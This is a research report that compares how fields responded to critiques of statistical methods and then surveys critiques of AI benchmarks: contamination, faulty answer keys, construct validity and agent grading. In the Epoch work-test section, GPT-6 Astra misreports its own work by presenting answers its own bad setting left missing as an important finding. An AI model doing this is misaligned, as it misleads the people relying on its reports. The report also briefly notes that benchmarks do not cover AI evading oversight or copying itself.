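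Brain-imaging researchers therefore changed their defaults, and a cluster found at the old threshold now counts as weaker evidence. But the field absorbed the criticism only partly. The stricter setting still relies on the old theory, which works tolerably there, though error rates are often still above 5 per cent. Hardly anyone has re-examined the earlier studies. By 2018 Eklund and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 had used the most problematic setting. Findings with large clusters and very small p-values would probably survive a new analysis, while those just under the 5 per cent line might not. In most cases nobody can check, because for 25 years researchers had published pictures of brain maps and tables of their peaks without the underlying numbers, whereas geneticists routinely share their results for every variant.

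## What decides how a field responds?

Economists changed how they handle trending series, and geneticists largely stopped testing genes picked in advance, but psychologists still average questionnaire scores. These differences probably don't depend only on whether the critics were right. Meehl seems to have been largely right about significance tests, yet psychologists still test most theories in the way he objected to.

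The table below compares nine cases. Significance testing appears twice, because psychologists did a lot about p-hacking and small samples but little about Meehl's objection that predicting only the direction of a difference is too easy. A replacement counts as usable if ordinary researchers could have adopted it during the dispute. The strong form of a critique is the claim that the tool cannot support the usual conclusions, however carefully people use it.

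| Case | Usable replacement? | Cheap demonstration? | Past work at stake | Gatekeeper | Who pays for errors | Critic | Strong form true? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tails in finance theory | Not at first | Partly | Most of the field | None | Investors | Outsider | No | Domesticated |
| Option pricing after 1987 | Yes | Yes, the crash | Little | None | Traders | None needed | Yes | Mixed |
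| Banks' value at risk | Yes | Yes | Little | Strong on paper | Banks, then the public | Respected academics | Yes | Domesticated so far |
| Psychological measurement | No | No | Nearly all | Weak | People who take tests | Outsiders, later an insider | Unsettled | Domesticated |
| Meehl on significance tests | No | Yes | Nearly all | Journals, seldom active | Funders, the public | Leading insider | Largely | Domesticated |
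| P-hacking and small samples | Yes, for new studies | Yes | Much | Journals | Funders, the public | Insiders | Yes | Largely absorbed |
| Regressions on trending series | Yes | Yes | Much | None | Users of forecasts | Leading insiders | Yes | Absorbed |
| Candidate genes | Yes, with new data | No | Much | Journals, consortia | Funders, patients | Insiders | Largely | Absorbed |
| Clusters in brain scans | Yes | Yes | Thousands of papers | Software developers | Funders, patients | Insiders | Partly | Partly absorbed |

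### What separates the outcomes

Whether a field had a usable replacement for the criticized tool is the best, though imperfect, predictor of whether it changed. Econometricians, geneticists and brain-imaging researchers all had one and changed their methods. Psychologists could adopt preregistration after 2011, but they had no ready way to write theories that predict amounts, or to find out from old questionnaires whether anxiety is a quantity. Banking is the exception, because most large banks still calculate their capital from value at risk even though expected shortfall has been available since 1999 and works on the data they already have.

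A field's response seems to depend more on how much users have to give up than on whether the replacement works on existing data. Researchers adopted genome-wide studies, which needed new samples, and preregistration, which cannot be applied to finished studies. Economists could have regressed changes on changes long before 1974, but they would have lost the long-run relationships that interested them. Finance researchers in 1963 could have measured risk by the mean absolute deviation, but they would have given up Markowitz's convenient algebra. Cointegration and ARCH spread widely because they let people keep most of their theories and methods. Expected shortfall is easy to calculate, but it came as part of a package that raises many banks' capital requirements.

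Demonstrations that are easy to repeat do more to explain when a field changed. In econometrics, brain imaging and the dispute over p-hacking, critics ran the field's usual procedure on data with no real effects and kept getting positive results. Anyone with a computer could do the same. Economists had ignored Yule's warning for almost fifty years, and many brain-imaging researchers had ignored warnings about loose thresholds for over a decade, before someone did this. Candidate genes are a counterexample, because the decisive retest needed up to 443,000 people and most geneticists had moved on before it appeared. Value at risk is a counterexample of the opposite kind, because the two-loan example that discredits it takes a minute to work through but was not enough to change the field.

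In finance, this cause even predicts which half of the critique economists accepted. They came to accept heavy tails, which anyone could check by counting the days with extreme price changes, but rejected infinite variance, which nobody could show from a finite list of prices.

None of the nine cases shows a field absorbing a critique whose strong form was false. That is reassuring, but Meehl's objection and the case against value at risk show that a field can fail to absorb a critique that is right.

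The critic's standing explains the differences between these cases less well than one might expect. Mandelbrot and the physicists of the Ferguson Committee were outsiders and had limited success, but Meehl and Cohen were eminent psychologists, and authors in their field continued much as before. The outsiders had also claimed too much, Mandelbrot about infinite variance and the physicists about direct addition, so it is unclear whether their status or their mistakes limited their success.

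The remaining causes do not separate the outcomes:

- **Past work at stake.** Economists had decades of regressions to lose and changed anyway, while banks had hardly any published research to protect.
- **Gatekeepers.** FSL's developers changed a default setting within a year of the paper that embarrassed them. Econometrics changed without any such authority, and the Basel Committee, which has more formal power than any journal, is still waiting for governments to apply its rules.
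- **The cost of error.** Option traders lose their own money, and they repriced crash protection after a single terrible day. Geneticists lost much less by being wrong and changed too, whereas banks can lose billions and have moved slowly.

Who pays for the correction may matter more. Higher capital requirements cost banks money now, while taxpayers may share the cost of a later crisis. This explanation fits banking well, but it is easy to add another cause after seeing where the others fail.

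### Kuhn and Lakatos on waiting for an alternative

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn would have expected the availability of a replacement to matter. He argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists never abandon a *paradigm*, the framework of theory and method they share, merely because some evidence contradicts it, since some evidence always does. In his view, they give up one paradigm only by adopting another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, one function of a paradigm is to supply scientists with puzzles, and Kuhn thought that failure to solve a puzzle discredits the scientist rather than the theory. He wrote that someone who rejects a paradigm without a replacement looks to colleagues like "the carpenter who blames his tools".

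Cootner's reply to Mandelbrot fits this description closely, as does the long neglect of Yule, who had no replacement to offer. The banks' delay is consistent with Kuhn, who held only that an alternative is necessary for change. Geneticists come closer to a counterexample, because they turned to a better method, genome-wide studies, before it had clearly identified any variants for depression. The journal that banned p-values had even less to offer in their place, but it was one journal rather than a whole field.

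Kuhn thought a crisis could end in three ways: ordinary research solves the problem, scientists set it aside for a later generation, or a new paradigm wins. Engle's ARCH model is a fair example of ordinary research dealing with an anomaly, and psychologists have in effect set aside the question of whether anxiety is a quantity. No new paradigm won in any of the nine cases. Geneticists still believe that depression is partly inherited and have changed only how they look for the genes. A statistical tool is smaller than a paradigm, and a field can replace it without a revolution. Kuhn's theory therefore explains the delays better than the changes.

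Lakatos asked when loyalty to a theory is reasonable. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he distinguished the *hard core* of a research programme, which its members refuse to give up, from a *protective belt* of secondary assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its predicted path, Newtonian astronomers keep the law of gravitation and check whether the atmosphere has bent the light, or whether an unknown planet is pulling on the first one.

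Lakatos considered such adjustments respectable if they led to surprising predictions that came true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory and records of earlier sightings to predict that the comet of 1682 would return in 1758, and it did. Lakatos called a programme that produces such predictions *progressive*. In a *degenerating* programme, people invent theories only to accommodate facts they already know.

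The later candidate-gene research on depression looks like a degenerating programme. Researchers' explanations for failed replications produced new predictions, but most of those failed too. ARCH did better because it produced forecasts that could be checked, though it gets little credit for explaining the bunching of large price changes, which economists already knew about. Mandelbrot's programme began well, with a striking match between daily and monthly cotton prices, but suffered a setback when Officer found that the same comparison failed for shares.

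Lakatos's test is harder to apply to tools than to theories, because a variance or a p-value predicts nothing by itself. It also gives little guidance during a dispute. Lakatos wanted people to treat new programmes leniently, since they may need decades to succeed. He also thought it honest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as its failures are publicly recorded. By that standard, almost everyone in finance in 1965 was behaving reasonably, including Mandelbrot and Cootner.

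### When waiting is sound

Scientists who dropped every theory at the first contradiction would have lost both Newton's theory of gravitation and Copernicus's theory that the earth circles the sun. Kuhn's best example of justified patience is the moon's *perigee*, the point in its orbit closest to the earth, which slowly moves. For sixty years after Newton first calculated this motion, his theory gave only half the observed amount, and some people proposed changing the law of gravitation. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematicians had applied the theory wrongly and that the law could stand. Astronomers waited far longer for evidence that Copernicus was right. If the earth circles the sun, nearer stars should appear to shift against more distant ones during the year, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that nobody could detect the shift until 1838,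 almost three centuries after Copernicus published.

Lakatos put the principle strongly: "there is no refutation without a better theory". But he may not have meant that people must always wait for a better theory before giving up the one they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seemed to think it reasonable to abandon Marxism even if no rival theory could predict the fate of capitalism.

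Fields also have reason to be less patient with a faulty tool than with a faulty theory, because a faulty tool keeps producing false findings that people believe. Astronomers knew the size of the error in the moon's orbit, and waiting another year did not make their other observations less accurate. But in Granger and Newbold's simulation, 77 of 100 regressions between unrelated random walks were significant. If economists had published ten such regressions a year, each year of waiting would have added about eight false results to the literature.

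Waiting is therefore easiest to defend when researchers weaken their claims in the meantime and somebody is working on a replacement. Samuelson took this approach when he advised assuming a finite variance only as "a temporary loan." Finance researchers in the 1960s also had the excuse that stable distributions were hard to work with and the evidence for them was still thin. Economists who ignored their own textbooks' warnings about trending series had a much weaker excuse, because they could at least have checked their results on yearly changes.

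### Models that people use without believing them

Kuhn and Lakatos wrote mainly about what scientists accept. MacKenzie, whose history of finance theory is the source for this report's account of the 1987 crash, looks instead at what people use. He points out that a model built into an algorithm, a routine or a piece of equipment can have effects even if its users doubt it, do not understand it or have never heard of it.

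Banks, for example, used the Gaussian copula family of models to estimate the likely losses on a pool of loans or bonds. These models use a normal distribution to describe how defaults occur together. In 'The Formula That Killed Wall Street', MacKenzie and Spears (2013) drew on 114 interviews with market participants to study how banks developed and used the models. MacKenzie said in a talk that most of the banks' own modelling specialists did not believe in them, according to the blog Manchester Capitalism (2012). A trader with doubts still needed a figure that colleagues and other banks would recognise.

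If this is right, a critic can win the argument without changing what researchers do. The theory fits brain imaging, where specialists had known for years that a threshold of 0.01 was too loose, while most users kept their software's default. It also suggests that changing a default setting may change practice more than publishing another article. The theory's weakness is that it can explain the survival of almost any tool, since a tool that has lasted for decades will always be part of some routine. It explains less well why economists, who were just as used to ordinary regressions, gave up their habit.

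Finance theorists had a further defence in Milton Friedman's 1953 essay, which argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Merton Miller, a leading finance theorist at Chicago, told MacKenzie that his colleagues took this for granted: "Of course you don't worry about the assumptions." Critics who showed that returns were not normal were therefore challenging the kind of inaccuracy that many finance theorists had already agreed to accept. Samuelson objected that inaccuracy is always a fault, even if some inaccuracies are worse than others. Friedman's defence also works only where the predictions are good, and a normal curve predicts the worst days very badly.

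MacKenzie's best-known idea is *performativity*, in which using a model changes the thing it describes. He took the word from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for statements that do something, such as "I apologize". In the 1970s, Chicago traders used the Black–Scholes formula to find options that were mispriced relative to one another, then bought the cheap ones and sold the expensive ones. These trades moved prices closer to the formula. The economist Mark Rubinstein looked for the same discrepancies in Chicago prices from 1976 to 1978 and found that the formula fit well.

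Not just any formula would have come true. MacKenzie argues that if Black and Scholes had mistakenly published prices half as high, traders who sold at those prices would have lost money and stopped. Using a formula can also make the market fit it less well, which he calls *counterperformativity*. By 1987 many investors were using portfolio insurance, a technique derived from option theory that aims to stop a portfolio from falling below a set value, typically by selling as the market drops. If enough investors sell at once, they deepen the fall they wanted protection from. That may have happened in October 1987, when market prices stopped fitting the formula closely, but MacKenzie thinks nobody can determine how much portfolio insurance contributed.

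Performativity makes it harder to judge whether a critique is true, since a model can pass its tests for years partly because people use it, and then fail. Among the nine cases, this is mainly a problem for finance. A researcher who picks the wrong threshold does not change the genes or the resting brain's blood flow under study.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck suggested a bleaker explanation for slow change, that new ideas win when their opponents die. Several earlier studies had found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of Planck's claim on everyday research. Among 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still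 active, at a median age of 61.

They took each paper a star had published as senior author in the last five years of life and used an algorithm to find articles with similar words and keywords. Each group of articles counted as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive, matching the papers on journal, year, number of authors, the star's age and citations. If the two sets of subfields develop alike until the death and then diverge, the death is the likely cause.

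After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent.

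Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield, not from the star's established rivals. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept these newcomers out directly. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars had sat on a federal funding panel and another three had edited a journal. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous name. The increase was about 13 per cent where the star had been cited more than the median, and about 4 per cent, indistinguishable from zero, where the star had been cited less. Fewer outsiders also seem to have arrived where the star's collaborators controlled funding or journals, though many of those differences were too uncertain to rely on.

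The study shows that prominent people can affect who works on a subject, but it is only indirect evidence about how fields respond to claims that their tools are invalid. The newcomers rarely overturned the subfield's beliefs, and their total output did not rise, so they had moved their effort from other topics. The results also come only from the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying them to fields with a different structure.

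The deaths of a method's inventors explain little about how fields responded in the nine cases. Brain-imaging software changed within a year, while its original developers were still writing replies. Fisher died in 1962 and Stevens in 1973, but students still learn Fisher's significance tests and Stevens's four types of scale, because methods that are in every textbook no longer depend on their inventors.

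### How far to trust the comparison

Nine cases are too few to test seven causes. Leaving out the option traders, whose response was mixed, gives eight cases, with brain imaging counted as a field that changed. A column filled in by coin tosses would match those eight outcomes with at most one exception about 3.5 per cent of the time. With seven such columns, the chance that at least one would match this closely is about 22 per cent. The column for a usable replacement has one exception on the looser definition, which allows a replacement to require new data, and three on the stricter one.

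Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each dispute ended, which can bias them towards finding that the losing critics offered no usable alternative. Some entries could also easily change if the cases were defined differently. A historian who looked only at volatility research would say that finance absorbed Mandelbrot's critique, and one who treated significance testing as a single case would lose one of the clearest contrasts. Even the judgement that a critique was true depends partly on later work by the field that accepted it.

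The causes also affect one another. A replacement method may appear because a field has begun to take the criticism seriously, and it is then partly a result of the response rather than its cause. Granger, for example, helped to invent cointegration after showing that ordinary regressions failed.

The most serious problem is probably the choice of cases. These disputes are well known because somebody kept arguing, and none of the fields simply rejected the critique and carried on. Outright rejection may well be the most common response, but ignored critics leave little for historians to find. Some of those critics were presumably wrong, but others may have been right about tools that people still use.

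## What do critics say is wrong with AI benchmarks?

The dispute over AI benchmarks is unresolved, so the last column of its row in the table of cases must stay blank for now. Some critics want longer tests and accurate margins of error. The invalidating critique comes from others, who think that no set of questions, however carefully written and marked, could support what developers and journalists infer from the scores.

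*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022; first presented in 2021) gave an early version of the stronger view. Its title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argued that researchers similarly claimed too much when they treated ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a test of "visual understanding", or GLUE, a set of language exercises, as a test of "language understanding". Any such collection is finite and reflects the choices of the people who made it. They objected to calling these collections "general", but did not deny that they were useful for comparing systems on the tasks in them. They supported their objection with argument rather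 than measurements, most of which came later.

### From answers to a score

To score a model on a benchmark, a tester sends it each question with some instructions and compares its answers with reference answers. A short program usually marks the answers, though a person or another model may do it. A model that gets 400 of 500 questions right scores 80 per cent.

The score depends on more than the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes it roughly as

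score = *h*(ability; prompt, budget, judge) + error,

where *h* depends on the benchmark and its version, and the budget is how much computing the model may use on its answer. A tester who allows longer answers or rewords the instructions can get a different score from the same model. New versions of a test cause trouble too. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with two versions of its method. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a chart that joined the two would show progress speeding up at the join. Seven systems are very few, and the data are also compatible with a factor only slightly above 2.

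People usually use benchmark scores to judge whether a model can reason, whether a product built on it will do a job, and whether the finished work will be good enough once a human has checked it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that each of these judgements concerns a different thing and needs its own evidence. For example, a benchmark may show that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and a law firm may show that its lawyers catch most errors in AI-drafted memos. Even if both studies are sound, the first may not support the second, because the firm's memos involve searching for current cases and the benchmark does not. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of *hallucinations*, meaning made-up facts or sources, because of the tools' design. A preregistered study later found hallucinations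 on more than 17 per cent of queries.

### Noise

The mildest complaint is that benchmark scores are less precise than they look. If a model's true success rate is 80 per cent, its score on 500 questions will fall within about 3.5 points of that figure 95 per cent of the time. If two models take different 500-question tests, their scores would have to differ by about 5 points before an analyst could rule out luck. When both take the same test, a smaller gap may be enough, because hard questions lower both scores.

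Changes in how a benchmark is run can affect results more than chance does. A group that included researchers from Michigan, Stanford and Microsoft ran dozens of benchmarks and compared some of its model rankings with those of HELM, an older Stanford project. On ten benchmarks, the average correlation between the two sets of rankings was 0.74. On another four, where models wrote free-form answers that had to match a label exactly, it was 0.25, probably because HELM had first shown the models worked examples and the new group had not. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both projects, and with three models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

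Testers can fix all these problems by asking more questions, publishing their procedure and reporting margins of error.

### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is harder to fix because outsiders usually cannot see the training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions on a test and can solve 60 per cent of the rest. It will score 68 per cent and appear better than a model that has memorised nothing but can solve 65 per cent of the questions.

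Contamination varies in severity. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 disclosed that the model's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an example of leakage. OpenAI had used the portions that the benchmarks' makers publish for training, which is less serious than training on the test questions but still makes GPT-4 hard to compare with a model that never saw that data. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a similar practice in coding, where developers are thought to choose training examples that closely resemble a popular benchmark's tasks.

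Branford and Kraft also discuss FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned. OpenAI paid for the problems, and neither party disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with an impressive FrontierMath score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Readers therefore had to take the score on trust, but Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They give no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and a fresh set of secret problems would settle the matter.

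### Faulty questions

Contamination inflates models' scores, whereas wrong answer keys mostly lower them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit of six popular physics benchmarks by physics faculty and graduate researchers. Most of the model failures they reviewed came from errors in the reference answer or the grading, or from an ambiguous question. After they corrected or removed the faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over four attempts rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent on CMT-Benchmark.

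Part of the rise may come from the removals. If a model gets 47 of 100 questions right and reviewers remove 20 that it got wrong, its score rises to 47 out of 80, or 59 per cent, although no marks have changed. An audit can also bias the result if reviewers check answers marked wrong more closely than answers marked right, because they will then miss cases where a model matched a mistaken answer key. The most striking figure, 94.4 per cent on 54 problems from a benchmark called CritPt, is based on a rule under which a problem is solved if any of four attempts succeeds. A model with a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt would score about 94 per cent under that rule.

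None of this explains away a 31-point rise. For several months, people who read the published scores seriously underestimated what the best models could do in physics. But correcting the answer key fixes the problem, and the corrected tests still measure what their makers intended, the ability to solve closed physics problems.

### Twenty-nine reviewers and 445 benchmarks

A benchmark can have accurate answers, secret questions and narrow margins of error and still lack construct validity, which psychologists defined for their questionnaires in 1955. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They began with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language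 models. Screening by a language model cut these to 522, and human review cut them to 445. Twenty-nine experts then answered a list of questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its makers claimed.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
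| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare scores | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 per cent were measuring something whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". These and the benchmarks that gave no definition make up almost 60 per cent of the total. Makers also tended to use questions that were easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not reveal that it struggles with large numbers. In addition, 21.1 per cent of benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could reason correctly and still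 lose the mark for laying out its answer wrongly.

The review covers only what authors wrote down, which is an imperfect guide to how good their tests are. A benchmark could be excellent without a section on validity, or useless despite reporting everything the review looked for. The experts also often disagreed. When two of them read the same article, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low figure for statistical tests is easier to trust, since a reader can check an article for a margin of error. By that measure, most of the field had not yet addressed even the mildest complaint.

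### Two bias tests that track something else

Bean and colleagues could show that evidence of validity was missing, but showing that a particular test was invalid required running the tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues, the group that compared its rankings with HELM's, gave 56 benchmarks to 53 models and applied the procedure that Campbell and Fiske had used on personality tests in 1959. Seventeen of the benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and the other 39 concerned safety, with labels such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. The group dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores hardly differed and four that were too sensitive to formatting, then ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 and correlated the rankings. If the benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure,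 two tests of bias should rank models similarly, and a test of bias should agree less well with a test of reasoning.

Rankings on the capability tests were so similar that the tests barely separated reasoning from knowledge. Rankings on reasoning tests matched those on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched those on other reasoning tests. Desai and colleagues checked this with the Rasch model, which predicts answers from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They found that a single ability predicted the answers to a knowledge test and a reasoning test about as well as two separate abilities did. By contrast, correlations among safety tests of bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content were often near zero or negative, so a model that ranked as safe on one test might do badly on another with the same label.

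Scores on two bias tests may partly reflect how well a model reasons or how much it knows. BBQ gives a model a short story and a question that invites a stereotype. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. The average difference in correlation was 0.15, with an error range of 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. DecodingTrust-Fair asks models to guess from a person's race, sex, age and education whether he or she earns more than $50,000, and penalises them for predicting high incomes more often for one group than another. Its rankings followed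 those on knowledge tests more closely, but in reverse. A model that knows more about actual income differences may produce bigger gaps and get a worse score.

The format of a test also mattered. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing. Rankings for racial bias and sexual bias within one benchmark were closer to each other than rankings for sexual bias on two different benchmarks.

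A close match between knowledge and reasoning scores does not prove that either test fails, because better language models tend to be better at most things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. Weak agreement among safety tests does not prove that they are bad either, because "bias" may cover several unrelated faults. BBQ could not have agreed closely with all the other bias tests, since they agree poorly with one another. The case against BBQ accuracy is still good, because the wording of its questions explains the result. Tests for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, did well and separated cleanly from tests of reasoning and knowledge.

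### Who marks the agents?

Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as booking a flight on a mock website. These tests look more realistic, but they are harder to mark. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, divides the problems into three kinds: the tasks may be badly chosen, the simulated customer may not behave like a real one, and the judge may be wrong. He reports that agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in one benchmark. In another study, swapping the language model that played the customer changed success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

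Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 did not report a measure of agreement between judges that corrected for chance. Judges can often agree by chance because agents fail most hard tasks. If two judges each mark 90 per cent of attempts as failures at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The usual correction, *kappa*, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest value it could take. These two judges would have a kappa of 0, or 0.44 if they agreed 90 per cent of the time. Caban cites a preprint in which two people marking the same agents reached a kappa of 0.84 with each other. A language model reached 0.57 with the human markers, and a program that only searched the output for the expected words reached 0.05.

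The count of 26 is less damning than it sounds. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different faults, so they are not a fair sample, and five of the 55 did no marking. Some of the others used a program that always gives the same verdict on the same output, which leaves no disagreement between markers to measure. The verdict can still be wrong, as the idle airline agents showed. Caban also proposes multiplying the validity of the three parts, so that a test with 70 per cent valid tasks, an 80 per cent valid simulation and a 75 per cent valid judge would be at most 42 per cent valid. He calls this a heuristic, and it should be treated only as one, because the three numbers measure quite different things and their product may be meaningless.

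### The 194,955 questions

To support his argument, Caban cites other researchers' analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions. He writes that it found no coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus" of abilities central to losing control of AI, such as an AI evading human oversight, copying itself or doing AI research without help. If that finding were true, regulators who relied on public benchmarks would learn nothing from them about some of the worst risks.

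The number comes from Prandi and colleagues, who checked whether common benchmarks cover the risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They surveyed the benchmarks that five large developers report, selected five, and added Humanity's Last Exam. They left out tests of coding and mathematics because these seemed to have little to do with safety. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question with the capabilities and tendencies it tested. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. Three capabilities had no questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together had 17.

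"Zero coverage" therefore describes only six benchmarks, most of them general quizzes. It does not describe all the tests that developers report using, because the survey by Prandi and colleagues also lists SecureBio, a set of biosecurity tests that both OpenAI and Anthropic used and that is not among the six. The survey's total of 194,955 questions is also inflated. It includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but the exam itself has only 14,042. The rest are its small development sets and 99,842 practice questions that its makers took from other datasets. About half of the survey's total are therefore not benchmark questions in the ordinary sense. Removing them would not change the zeros, but it would change the percentages that people quote, such as the 88.2 per cent of questions said to bear on harmful manipulation. Most of those are ordinary factual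 questions, which count because a wrong answer could be a hallucination.

The general-knowledge tests that companies quote in their announcements contain almost nothing about the most dangerous capabilities, so a high score is no evidence of safety. Prandi and colleagues say in their abstract that public benchmarks are not enough "on their own", and their evidence supports that limited claim for the six benchmarks they examined.

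### Epoch's own work

The complaints so far concern the test or its label, but a user may not care what a benchmark measures in theory as long as its scores predict which model will do the job. In October 2026, Epoch AI tried models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. It graded each result against the requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

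A score of 65 per cent was still a fail, because an editor would have sent back every one of those tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of its runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read, despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. The average may understate progress a little, because Epoch had dropped a simple charting task from the test after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably most of the time.

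Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. This agreed with the work test, where the two models were level. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two that led the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two were roughly tied on the index, but on Epoch's work test GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

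The index scores would not have helped a manager at Epoch choose between these two models. Epoch is one employer with a small set of tasks, graded by people who knew what they wanted, and a bank or a hospital might find the reverse order. That possibility also makes the result hard to dismiss, because no single index can give the right order if the order depends on the employer. The benchmarks in the index still have some value, since the two models that led it were far ahead of those from a year or two earlier. They seem to separate generations of models much better than rivals within a generation.

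### What an average leaves out

A test can also mislead users of AI even if it measures the right thing and predicts average performance perfectly. Two AI assistants for hospital pharmacists may both answer 95 per cent of questions correctly. If one makes spelling mistakes and the other sometimes multiplies a dose by ten, the hospital needs to know which is which, but their scores are the same. More generally, Reynolds points out that a mean can hide differences between cases that a later decision depends on.

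This criticism is the closest to Mandelbrot's, but here any heavy tail is in the harm failures cause, which the score does not record. A mark of 0 or 1 has a finite variance, so the average score becomes more stable as questions are added. Suppose one use in 10,000 causes $1 million of damage, and all other errors are trivial. The expected damage is about $100 per use. But a benchmark with 1,000 questions has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such failure, in which case a developer who used it to estimate average damage would get a figure close to zero.

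A model that passes every trial in a test can still fail many times in wide use. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent, so a developer who sees no failures can rule out only rates above that, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, ten million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. The bound shrinks in proportion to the number of trials, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials with no failures.

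In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented a method for predicting, from fewer trials, how risky the worst request to a language model will be. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that each test request would produce a dangerous answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Most requests have a tiny probability, but a few are much riskier, and when millions of people use a model, somebody will eventually send a request riskier than any in the test.

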